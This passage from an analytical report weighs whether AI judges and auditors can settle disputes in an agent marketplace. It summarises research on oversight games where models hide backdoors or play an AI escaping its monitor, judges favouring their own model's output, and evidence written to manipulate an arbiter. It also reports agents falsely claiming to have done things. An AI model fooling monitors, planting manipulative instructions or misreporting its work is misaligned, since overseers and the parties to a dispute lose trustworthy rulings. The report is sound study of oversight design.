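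F1 makes these results look better than they are. Nearly half of the file and database traces and exactly half of the office traces were successes, so a program that marked every trace a success would score between 62 and 67. DeepSeek with tools scored between 73 and 83.

| Task | Failed work passed, without tools | Failed work passed, with tools | Good work rejected, without tools | Good work rejected, with tools |
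|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
| Databases | 70% | 57% | 11% | 6% |
| Spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |
| Presentations | 11% | 11% | 54% | 21% |
| Multi-step web search | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |

On files and presentations, tools helped DeepSeek recognise good work but hardly helped it catch bad work. On web searches, it passed more bad work with tools than without them. These changes would benefit honest sellers more than cheated buyers. GPT-5-mini did better on spreadsheets, where tools cut the share of failed work it passed from 37% to 9%.

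DeepSeek usually used its tools. Depending on the task, 40% to 67% of its remaining errors came from misreading what a tool returned, and at most about 22% came from failing to call a necessary tool. Allowing more rounds of interaction with the environment improved its scores. Extra reasoning helped less consistently, and GPT-5-mini did worse overall at its highest reasoning setting than at medium.

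In the sale, a judge with tools could inspect the delivered file because it still exists. But a web page may have changed since an agent read it, and nobody can replay a payment, so the marketplace would have to save that kind of evidence when the agent acts.

### Side effects and broken rules

An agent may complete its task and do something harmful along the way, such as ordering three extra products. Lù and colleagues asked their experts whether each agent had taken unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects. The published percentages imply that the experts found such actions in 72 of the 1,106 traces, or 6.5%.

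GPT-4o caught 66 of the 72 cases, but it flagged about 860 traces in total, so only 7.7% of its flags were correct, compared with 6.5% if it had flagged every trace. The most precise judge, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was correct in 14.1% of its approximately 227 flags but missed 40 of the 72 cases.

The same judges were much better at noticing when an agent was repeating itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught about 95% of these traces, and around 83% of its flags were right. Repetition occurred in about half of the traces and is visible in the list of actions, whereas to recognise a side effect, a judge has to know what the user would not have wanted, which the instructions rarely spell out.

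Checking the final result cannot replace assessing the agent's conduct. Ma and colleagues used a program to compare the final database with the expected one. In 52% of the GPT-5.4 runs that came close to the expected state, the AI judge still failed the agent, mainly for wrong details, inaccurate information or unwanted extra changes. The experts in the study gave only an overall pass or fail, so the study does not show how often the judge was right about unwanted changes.

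None of the four benchmarks scores rule-breaking separately. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' analysis of the 78 traces that most methods got wrong with Qwen2.5-VL. In 27 of them, the agent had ignored a condition of the task, for example by choosing a parking lot that was not the nearest, and the judges missed it. An agent can likewise break a marketplace rule, such as "do not pass customer data to a subcontractor", and still produce a good file.

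Judges may also find a rule and then excuse the breach. One of Shi and colleagues' tasks told an agent to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The agent left one copy of each file behind. The judge considered both readings of the instruction and called the agent's reading "defensible and consistent", but the official answer required every copy to move. The benchmark counts the judge's verdict as a reasoning error. In a commercial dispute, the same verdict might be a reasonable interpretation of a badly written term, and more accurate judges would not make the term clearer.

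### Weaker judges and stronger agents

The seller might use a more capable model than the marketplace can afford for its judge. Researchers who study scalable oversight ask whether a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. One of their methods is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The idea is that a weak judge may miss the flaw in a persuasive argument but can recognise it once an opponent points it out. Kenton and colleagues tested debate with language models in 2024. They and others found that a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger model.

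Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the result depends on the gap between the two. They set up four games between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it:

- In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis.
- In Mafia, five Guards try to work out which player is secretly eliminating the others.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a program and the Guard inspects the code.
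- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor.

Each model received Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, for its skill in each role. The probability that a Guard with rating E_G beats a Houdini with rating E_H is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the Houdini's rating in a game is 400 points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins about 9% of the time. But a higher general rating does not necessarily give a model the same advantage in every game, so Engels and colleagues plotted skill in each role against general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

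In Debate, more capable models were better judges, while debaters' success hardly changed with their ability. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Houdinis, which write backdoors, more than the Guards, which try to detect them, because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guards than those from weaker models.

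Engels and colleagues then used the fitted trends to estimate what would happen with a chain of supervisors. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. The chain succeeds only if every step does:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Two steps that each succeed 75% of the time will both succeed only 56% of the time. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The estimates fall further for more capable systems.

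These figures are projections from short games and depend on the fitted trends, but they suggest that a weak arbiter would have an easier job than a weak auditor. In a dispute, the buyer's agent has a strong incentive to point out flaws in the seller's case, as in a debate. An auditor that inspects a trace alone is closer to the Guard in Backdoor Code. The arbiter loses its advantage if the two sides work together to deceive it, which Engels and colleagues did not test.

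Later work gives some reason for optimism that weaker models can judge stronger ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites research in which small specialised verifiers improved some aspect of a strong model's performance. In Ma and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 34% of the tasks as an agent, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 42% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. As a judge, however, it agreed with experts on 86% of a sample that included traces from both stronger models. Ma and colleagues do not give its accuracy for each agent, so it may have been less accurate on traces from the strongest.

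The judge also knew things the agents did not, including the completion criteria and exactly what had changed in the database. A marketplace could give its judge a similar advantage in the sale by providing the expert answers for the seller's 500 test records. Even a weak judge could then count how many the labelling agent had got wrong.

### Outcomes, omissions and intent

A weaker judge is most likely to assess an agent correctly when checking an answer is easier than finding it. One task in AJ-Bench asks for three films from 2024 that opened on the same day in the United States and mainland China. An agent may have to search through many films to find three, but the judge checked one of them by opening three web pages that listed the release dates.

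Labelled data offers less of this advantage, because deciding whether a customer message is a "complaint" takes about as much skill when checking the label as when assigning it. The buyer saves money only by checking fewer records, such as 200 instead of 10,000.

Omissions are harder to judge because nothing in the trace draws attention to them. In another of Lù and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. To catch an omission, a judge has to check the trace against a list of what should have happened. In the sale, that list could include passing on the 5% limit and checking a sample before delivery.

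Judging an agent's intent takes more than checking whether its claims are true. When the web agent claimed to have applied a filter, a judge with access to the page could have established that the claim was false, but not whether the agent was mistaken or lying. None of the four benchmarks asked people to label intent, so their scores are little evidence of whether an AI judge can distinguish carelessness from fraud.

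The games Mafia and Backdoor Code come closer to measuring judges' accuracy, because the researchers assigned the deceptive roles and so knew who was lying. As models became more capable, they improved faster at detecting the Mafia player than at playing that role. This is encouraging, but the model looking for deception in these games knows that someone has been told to deceive. A judge in a market doesn't know this, and may find a defect in a delivered program without being able to tell whether the seller put it there on purpose.

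### Which disputes a judge could settle

Suppose half of all disputed deliveries are bad, and the judges make errors at the rates that Ma and colleagues measured. Their rulings would then be right this often:

| Judge | When it rules for the seller | When it rules for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 84% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 84% |

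As calculated earlier, an arbiter needs 92.5% accuracy to decide a $2,000 dispute alone if a human ruling costs $150. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could therefore reject the buyer's claim alone but should send the case to a person before taking the seller's money. Letting it reject the claim alone is still a close call, because its rulings for the seller would be right only 86% of the time if its true rate of passing failed work were 12%, the top of the plausible range. For a $500 dispute, the required accuracy drops to 70%, which every judge in the table meets.

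Automatic penalties are much harder to justify for side effects. The bond in the earlier example deterred skimping only if guilty sellers were at least 24 percentage points more likely than innocent sellers to lose it. In Lù and colleagues' study, the most precise judge of side effects flagged 44% of the guilty and about 19% of the innocent, a gap of 25 points. Even if that judge examined every delivery, the bond would barely deter anyone, and nearly one honest seller in five would lose its money. GPT-4o flagged more than three-quarters of the innocent.

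The accuracy of current judges supports different uses for different questions in the sale.

| Question | Reasonable use of an AI judge |
|---|---|
| Did 10,000 records arrive on time? | None, since a program can check this |
| Are the 24 rejected labels wrong under clear definitions? | Decide small claims, and advise a person on large ones |
| Did the seller's agent carry out the checks the contract required? | Search the trace for each required step and report any that are missing |
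| Did any agent do something harmful that the contract did not mention? | Suggest traces for a person to read, without a penalty |
| Did the seller knowingly deliver bad labels? | Gather evidence for a person to assess |

Judges are more dependable when a marketplace averages many verdicts, for example to calculate a seller's reputation. Wang and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate, once using their best judge's verdicts and once using human labels, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. However, the choice of judge could move an agent by up to 13 places.

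A marketplace would also need to test its judge on its own disputes, because the agents in these benchmarks were mostly trying to complete their tasks, with no money at stake and no reason to mislead the judge. If the judge passed 5% of bad work, the marketplace would need about 460 bad deliveries with reliable human labels to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the judge's model, since a new version might reject good work much more often than the old one.

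## Independence, manipulation and checks on the auditor

A marketplace could test its judge on its own disputes, find that 90% of the rulings were right, and still have a judge that favours some sellers. Suppose half of all disputed deliveries are bad, and some sellers' agents run on the same model as the judge. The judge might have these invented error rates:

| Seller's agent | Bad work the judge passes | Good work the judge rejects | Correct rulings |
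|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the judge | 18% | 2% | 90% |
| Different model | 2% | 18% | 90% |

The judge is right equally often in both groups, but an honest seller whose agent uses a different model is nine times as likely to lose its payment. Even separate accuracy figures for the two groups would not show this difference.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favour the output of its own model or of related models. It is hard to measure because a judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, get around this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every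 question, without names and in shuffled order. The bias in favour of an answer is

D = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it).

First place is rank 1, so a positive D means that the model placed its own answer higher than the other judges did. D averaged 1.22 places, out of a possible seven, and all eight models favoured their own answers. It ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also thought they were the best, so its D was only 0.97.

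Scores and rankings can give different impressions of how a judge treats its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A marketplace operator who looked only at the scores would conclude that Terra judged its own answers harshly.

Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' opinions, so it is still possible that a model is sometimes right about an answer the others undervalue. However, this would have to happen with all eight models to explain the result.

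The bias extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older model families with public weights. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because judges found each piece of text from their own family about twice as predictable, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral judges, so a marketplace can't assume that every judge has it.

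Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the scoring criteria didn't help either. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes a more direct method, which changes a judge's internal activity while it decides. Three of four versions reversed 97% of the biased verdicts, but the method also disturbed verdicts in which the judge had rightly preferred its own answer. A marketplace that rents its judge can't use this method, because it won't have access to the model's internals.

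A related bias has a simpler remedy, which is for the auditor to start a new conversation for each review. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models assess actions such as writing code or forwarding confidential documents. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct if they had just taken it in the same conversation than if they saw it in a new one. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias, and merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its ratings. In the invented sale, a quality check that the seller's agent ran in the same session as its other work would therefore be weak evidence.

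Starting the judge afresh does not remove its preference for familiar output. If the judge and the labelling agent share a model, both may read a message that complains and asks for a refund as a "refund request", and the judge will then find no error. The marketplace could record which model each agent uses and exclude judges that run on related models. With three agents in the sale, this could rule out three model families and leave only a weaker judge.

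### Order and length

Irrelevant features of the evidence, such as the order in which it is presented, can also affect a verdict. Awuni and colleagues showed their judges each pair of answers in both orders, and the judges changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of cases. Random inconsistency alone would not exceed 50%, and the judges picked the first answer 78% of the time. Newer judges seem much better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 judges, reports an average position bias of 0.020 for three Claude models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5.

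Researchers often correct for order effects by asking a judge twice, with the order swapped, and counting any disagreement as a tie. That would have left more than half the comparisons by Awuni and colleagues' judges without a winner. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping also lowered three models' accuracy on adversarial examples by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points. An arbiter could still read the buyer's case first in one run and the seller's first in another, and send the dispute to a person if the rulings differ.

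The evidence is mixed on whether AI judges favor longer answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after they allowed for which model had written it. But a longer medical answer may contain more useful information. *Judging the Judges* separates the effect of length from that of information by comparing answers with padded and truncated versions. Three models preferred the padding, Claude preferred the shorter answer and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five usually preferred the longer answer when it was more complete. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias in any of its 21 judges. A marketplace would have to test its own judge, and could limit both sides to the same length in the meantime.

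### What a panel adds

A panel of different models seems a natural way to cancel out individual biases. For three independent judges who are each right with probability p, the majority calculation used earlier becomes

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.9, this is 97.2%. Now suppose that in a proportion s of cases all three judges share one draw, so they are all right or all wrong together. The majority's accuracy becomes

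A = sp + (1 − s)(3p² − 2p³).

If s is 0.5, A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.972 = 93.6%. The panel is still more accurate than one judge, but its advantage is halved. Adding judges who share the same draw would not help much, since even an unlimited number could reach only 95%.

In this simple model, s is also the correlation between any two judges' errors, which researchers can measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. On 400 comparisons with known answers, the three models were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A majority vote of independent judges this accurate would have been right 98.2% of the time. With s = 0.56, the formula predicts 94.7%, and the three models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

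Another way to express the loss is the effective number of judges, meaning how many independent judges would provide the same amount of statistical information. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The three models were worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.2 independent ones. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have scored about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they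 were still wrong in 9% of cases.

People also disagree about many of those sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. But panels have similar trouble with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which model was right.

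Using models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Sharing a developer raised that rate by only about two percentage points, and more accurate models agreed on their errors more often. GenLayer therefore cannot assume that its validators' mistakes are independent just because they use different models.

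Mixing strong models with weaker ones makes their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, and the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on one test and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. On the first test, however, the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok did better without the small models.

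### Evidence written to sway the judge

The buyer and seller write much of what an arbiter reads, and each can write it to influence the ruling. Some of this is ordinary advocacy. But a language model receives both its instructions and the evidence as text, so it may mistake part of a party's submission for an instruction. This can happen by accident, for example if one of the customer messages in the sale says "please treat this as a complaint". The arbiter has to decide whether the label fits that message rather than follow the request.

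The first defence is to keep evidence apart from instructions. The marketplace can give the judge its rules through a separate channel and mark everything from the parties as material to assess. Marking alone may fail, so the marketplace should also limit the judge's powers. Tomašev and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system in which a separate program controls where information may flow and blocks forbidden actions even if someone misleads the model. In the sale, a payment program could accept only the remedies in the contract and send money only to the buyer's and seller's registered accounts. A misled judge could still pick the wrong winner but could not send the $2,000 to anyone else.

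Structured submissions leave less room for manipulation. The buyer would enter the number of records it checked, the labels it rejected and the contract term behind each rejection, and a program would reject anything that did not fit the form. But a form can also exclude relevant information, such as an unexpected reason why a label is wrong, so it needs a short field for explanations. The judge should treat that field with more caution than the rest.

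In independent retrieval, the arbiter obtains the facts itself, for example by taking the contract and delivered file from the marketplace's log instead of from the parties. Retrieval from the open web is riskier because someone may have planted misleading material there. Tomašev and colleagues recommend screening such material before an agent uses it and escalating any attempt at manipulation. Signed records from before the dispute are safer because neither side knew then what it would need to prove.

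These defences do not make the two sides equally good at arguing. No study appears to have directly tested whether the party with the stronger agent wins more disputes. Kota tested AI arbiters, as did Wen and colleagues, but neither study had agents argue for either side. Indirect evidence is inconsistent. Stronger agents got better prices in Anthropic's Project Deal, but more capable models were hardly more persuasive in Engels and colleagues' debates.

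A marketplace could test whether an agent's skill affects rulings by rerunning closed disputes with the agents swapped. Suppose a strong agent argues for the buyer and a weak one for the seller, and then they change places. If the buyer wins both times, the evidence probably decided the case. If the strong agent wins both times, its skill may have decided it. Over many disputes, the share the strong agent wins on both sides, minus the share the weak agent wins on both sides, would estimate the advantage of having the stronger agent. If that advantage were large, the marketplace could offer both parties the same model to prepare their submissions.

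### Who picks and pays the auditor

An auditor's owner may have an interest in the result even if its model does not. A marketplace that takes a 3% commission on each sale that isn't canceled would earn $60 if its auditor let a $2,000 sale go through and nothing if the auditor canceled it. Letting sellers choose and pay the auditor would be worse, because they could move their business to whichever auditor raised the fewest objections. A fixed fee from a common fund, paid regardless of the findings, would remove the direct incentive, but the threat of losing the contract would remain unless the auditor had a fixed term.

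Whoever chooses the judges can also influence the outcome. When Awuni and colleagues changed the mix of model families on a panel, 18.5% of the pairwise results differed from those of a balanced panel. A seller with thousands of sales a year has much more reason to lobby for a favourable mix than a buyer that makes one purchase. A random draw like ADRP's does not remove this influence, because somebody still decides which judges are in the pool.

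Tomašev and colleagues call the larger danger capture. A safe market needs some central infrastructure, such as a register of identities and the power to stop agents. A powerful company or group of agents that gained control of it could switch off the safeguards or turn them against competitors. In the sale, whoever controlled the register could shut out the seller without a ruling. Tomašev and colleagues suggest independent overseers and competition among licensed private auditors. Competition would make it easier to replace a poor auditor, but it could also reward lenient ones if firms chose their own auditors.

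### Separation of powers

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes dividing control of an agent market in the way that constitutions divide control of a state. Ruan's "logic monopoly" is an arrangement in which the same agents plan a job, carry it out and assess the result. The proposal gives these functions to three branches:

- Legislation sets the rules and limits of a job before it starts. In the sale, this would include the 5% error limit.
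- Execution carries out the job within those limits. The labelling agent would work in a restricted environment that records its actions.
- Adjudication checks the result before anyone releases it. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", a body under human control that operates through rules in software.

Ruan adds that the three branches cannot credibly vouch for their own integrity, and relies on a public ledger to expose misconduct. The ledger would let outsiders see, for example, that the adjudicators had ruled for the same seller 50 times in a row. Someone would still have to notice the pattern and find out whether the seller had been right.

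The companion proposal *AgentCity*, which Ruan co-wrote, sets rules for the human adjudicators. A panel needs at least five members, and preferably seven. Adjudicators may not rule on cases that involve their own agents, and no one may repeatedly be the sole approver of the same type of decision. Adjudicators also deposit money, which they can lose if two-thirds of the panel votes to remove them.

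*AgentCity* argues that these deposits make bribery irrational, because corrupting enough adjudicators would cost 67% to 80% of the job's value. This is true only if the briber cannot gain more than the bribes cost. In the $2,000 sale, each of seven adjudicators would deposit $286, and bribing five would cost about $1,430. A party that stood to win the full $2,000 would still profit by about $570.

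The separation is also incomplete. The system's "clerk" agents inspect procedures and prepare evidence, and *AgentCity* assumes for now that they are trustworthy. Its planned experiments simulate the human adjudicators, so they would not show whether real people could handle the workload. Ruan's proposal is a working paper without peer review, from the foundation behind the blockchain it recommends. It illustrates the design only with a case study on paper, and Ruan says more work is needed on when participants would accept such rulings as legitimate. A marketplace could apply the basic principle without that blockchain by having different organisations write the rules, run the auditor and hear appeals.

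### Checking the auditor

Seeded test cases check an auditor's findings against known answers. The marketplace could take a correctly labelled file, change 12% of the labels, and mix the file in with real deliveries. If the auditor caught every one of 300 such files, the marketplace could be 95% confident that the auditor misses fewer than 1% of similar breaches. Correctly labelled files are just as important, because they show how often the auditor accuses honest sellers.

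The marketplace can use matched pairs of files to test a judge for partiality. It could submit two files with the same number and kind of errors, one from the judge's own model family and one from another. Other pairs could differ only in the seller's name, the length of the submission or the order of the evidence. These tests would show the difference between the two groups in the table at the start of this section.

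A good test result means little if the auditor can recognise the tests, so test cases should closely resemble current disputes, and the people who run the auditor should not know which cases are tests.

Seeds cover only the faults that someone thought to include. To find others, people can re-review a random sample of real decisions, including cases in which the auditor found nothing wrong. The review should be blind, meaning that reviewers reach their own verdict before they see the auditor's. Their agreement is not the same as the auditor's accuracy, however. If the auditor is right 90% of the time, the reviewer is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on only

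0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%

of cases with two possible verdicts. The auditor would look worse than it is. If they shared the same misconceptions, it would look better. Human labels can be noisy too. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained annotators agreed on only 66.5% of the comparisons. A third reviewer should therefore settle disagreements.

The auditor's operator should publish separate rates for false accusations and missed breaches, with the number of cases behind each. It should also break these figures down by type of dispute and by the model each seller's agent uses.

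An appeal gives the losing party a way to correct a mistake in its own case, but the appeal judge needs to make different mistakes. Suppose two judges are each wrong in a proportion e of cases, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. If the first judge is wrong, the second will repeat the error with probability

e + ρ(1 − e).

If each judge errs 10% of the time and their errors have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, an appeal judge will repeat the first judge's error 60% of the time, compared with 10% for an independent judge. A small model would share fewer errors, but the small models in the study were right only about 66% of the time and would overturn about a third of the correct rulings. A person is a better choice for disputes over large sums. The rate of successful appeals is a poor measure of accuracy, because parties appeal only when they know they have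 lost and can afford the fee.

The marketplace should decide in advance when to suspend an auditor. Suppose it allows false accusations in 5% of honest cases and suspends any auditor that makes 30 or more in 400 seeded honest cases. An auditor with a true rate of 5% would be suspended by chance about 2% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% about 96% of the time. A body other than the auditor's operator should apply the rule, reassign the suspended auditor's open cases and reopen its recent rulings of the same kind.

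### Who audits the auditor?

If an auditor needs checking, so does whoever checks it, and the chain seems to have no end. Adding another AI judge only makes the chain longer.

Each further check on an auditor can be much smaller than the one before it and can use a different kind of evidence. If an auditor reads 1,000,000 transactions a day, another system could recheck 1,000 of its decisions at random, and people could recheck 50 of those, which would take a little over eight hours at ten minutes each. Some checks rely on facts that need no further judgement. The marketplace can test whether the auditor finds errors it planted in a file, and anyone can recalculate a hash. The buyer and seller also each have a reason to expose mistakes that favour the other. Courts rely on a similar compromise, in which a final appeal ends the case even though the last judges can be wrong.

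Checks on an auditor, like the layers of defence in a market, need to fail for different reasons. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of breaches together miss 1%, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.56, they miss 6%. The checks also work less well for some questions than for others. The marketplace can plant wrong labels in a file and know the right answer, but it can't create a similar test of whether a seller took reasonable care, since people who know all the facts may still disagree.

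## What legal force an AI ruling has

If the buyer takes its complaint about the labels to an AI arbiter and loses, a program can pay the seller within seconds. A court might later treat the ruling as binding, as a promise that was kept or broken, or only as the reason for the payment.

### Payment, promise and award

An escrow program that holds the $2,000 can pay the seller, but the payment does not settle who was legally entitled to the money. In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) distinguish execution from agreement. Code can carry out a payment reliably, but it does not supply the consent, governing law or remedies that a contract needs. A court that found the payment wrong could order the seller to return the money, even if the program cannot reverse the payment.

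The ruling may also have force as part of a contract. If a clause commits both companies to accept the arbiter's decision, the loser breaches the contract by ignoring it, and the winner can sue. But this is an ordinary lawsuit, in which the loser can argue that it never agreed to the clause or that the clause is unfair.

The winner of an arbitration can get a court judgment without litigating the dispute. Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can’t Issue Confirmable Awards* quotes the rule, section 9 of the US Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) of 1925. If the parties agreed that a court may enter judgment on the award, either of them has a year to ask the court to confirm it. Confirmation turns the award into a court judgment, and the court must grant it unless one of a few statutory exceptions applies.

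| Effect of the ruling | Where its force comes from | What the winner must do | How the loser can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow payment | The program holds the money | Nothing | Sue to get the money back |
| Contractual decision | The parties' promise to accept it | Sue for breach if the loser refuses | Raise ordinary contract defences |
| Arbitral award | An arbitration statute | Ask a court to confirm it | Prove one of the statutory grounds |

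A winner paid from escrow rarely needs a court. Whether an AI system can legally be an arbitrator therefore matters mainly to a loser that wants its money back and a winner owed more than the escrow holds.

### Non-human arbitrators in the United States

The Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) does not define "arbitrator". Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, argues that courts cannot confirm a ruling made without a human decision-maker, even if both parties wanted one. The Supreme Court gives the words of a statute the ordinary meaning they had when Congress passed it, and dictionaries of the period defined an arbitrator as a person. The Act also lets arbitrators summon witnesses to "attend before them", a phrase that does not easily describe sending testimony to a program.

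Section 10 of the Act lets a court vacate an award, or set it aside, on four grounds:

- Someone procured the award by corruption, fraud or undue means.
- The arbitrators were evidently partial or corrupt.
- The arbitrators were guilty of misconduct, such as refusing to hear relevant evidence.
- The arbitrators exceeded their powers or failed to reach a definite decision.

Evans thinks the grounds for vacating an arbitration award assume a decision-maker capable of wrongdoing. If skewed training data led an AI arbiter to favour some sellers, courts could not correct this because it would not be "partiality" as they understand the word. Evans calls this the "vacatur gap".

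Some of the grounds for overturning an arbitration award may still work when the arbiter is an AI. The fraud ground can cover fraud by a party as well as by an arbitrator, so it might apply to a seller that hid instructions to the judge in its evidence. An arbiter that awarded $5,000 under a contract that capped awards at $2,000 would have exceeded its powers whether or not it understood the cap. Partiality is the hardest ground to apply to an AI, but it is the one a seller would want to use if the judge favoured agents that ran on its own model.

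The main argument on the other side is party autonomy. Imre Szalai, a law professor whose work Evans discusses, points out that merchants campaigned for the FAA because they wanted quick, cheap decisions, and argues that the Act is flexible enough to include AI arbitration. Evans replies with *Hall Street v. Mattel*, in which the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds for review by contract. Evans argues that they therefore can't redefine "arbitrator" either. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the Act lists its grounds for review but leaves "arbitrator" undefined. Letters Blogatory agrees with Evans about the statute but is not confident that courts would, because they have sometimes given party autonomy too much weight to promote arbitration.

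The closest American case, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, did not settle the matter. The losing party claimed that a human arbitrator had handed the decision to ChatGPT. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the 29-page award arrived 15 days after the final written arguments, over the holidays, and allegedly contained facts that neither side had submitted. A federal court dismissed the case in December 2025 without deciding whether the arbitrator had let ChatGPT decide. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* explains that the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 needed to bring it to federal court on other grounds.

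A dispute over $2,000 would normally face the same obstacle. In *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a federal court with jurisdiction to pause a lawsuit for arbitration can later confirm or vacate the award, according to the College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026* (2026). That would not help the buyer, whose lawsuit would not have qualified for federal court. The buyer would have to go to a state court, and Letters Blogatory leaves open whether an AI ruling could count as an award under state arbitration law.

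An American arbitration award does not generally have to give reasons. Missing reasons are not among the four grounds for vacating an award, and neither are ordinary mistakes of fact or law. Evans suggests that the constitutional right to due process may require a reasoned decision that parties can understand and challenge. But Evans accepts that private arbitration is generally outside the Constitution's scope, and American courts regularly confirm unexplained awards by human arbitrators. Companies that want reasons can require them in the contract, and an arbiter that then gave none might have exceeded its powers.

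### England and other countries

Kessler, in *Can AI be an arbitrator?*, expects a similar result in England, because the Arbitration Act 1996 was drafted with human arbitrators in mind. The parties could still agree by contract to accept an AI's decision. English companies already do something similar when they let an accountant fix the price of shares. Kessler thinks English courts might also recognise an AI award made under foreign law, although the loser could object on public policy grounds.

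An English award must contain reasons unless the parties agree otherwise. A court can set it aside for a serious irregularity that caused substantial injustice, such as unfair treatment of one side or a failure to deal with an issue. The loser may also be able to appeal on a point of English law, with the court's permission, but the parties can exclude such appeals in their contract, and agreeing to do without reasons has the same effect. The loser can therefore have more room to contest a misreading of the contract in England than in the United States, provided that an arbitration statute covers the ruling.

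Evans notes that Portugal and the Netherlands require arbitrators to be natural persons, and that France does so for domestic cases. If the buyer and seller were in different countries, the winner would probably rely on the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards. Akin's *International Arbitration* identifies two possible objections to enforcing an award drafted with AI: that it was not "made by arbitrators", as the treaty requires, or that enforcing it would violate local public policy.

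### What a human signature adds

The American Arbitration Association avoids much of this uncertainty by having a human arbitrator review and sign each award its AI tool drafts. According to the blog Letters Blogatory, this arrangement is probably consistent with the Federal Arbitration Act. Schmitz, a scholar interviewed by Bloomberg Government, likewise calls enforceability questionable only if no human signs off on the award.

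A court may annul a signed arbitral award if the arbitrator left the reasoning to AI. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes it as the first publicly reported annulment of its kind. The court held that AI must not drive the decision, though it did not ban AI assistance.

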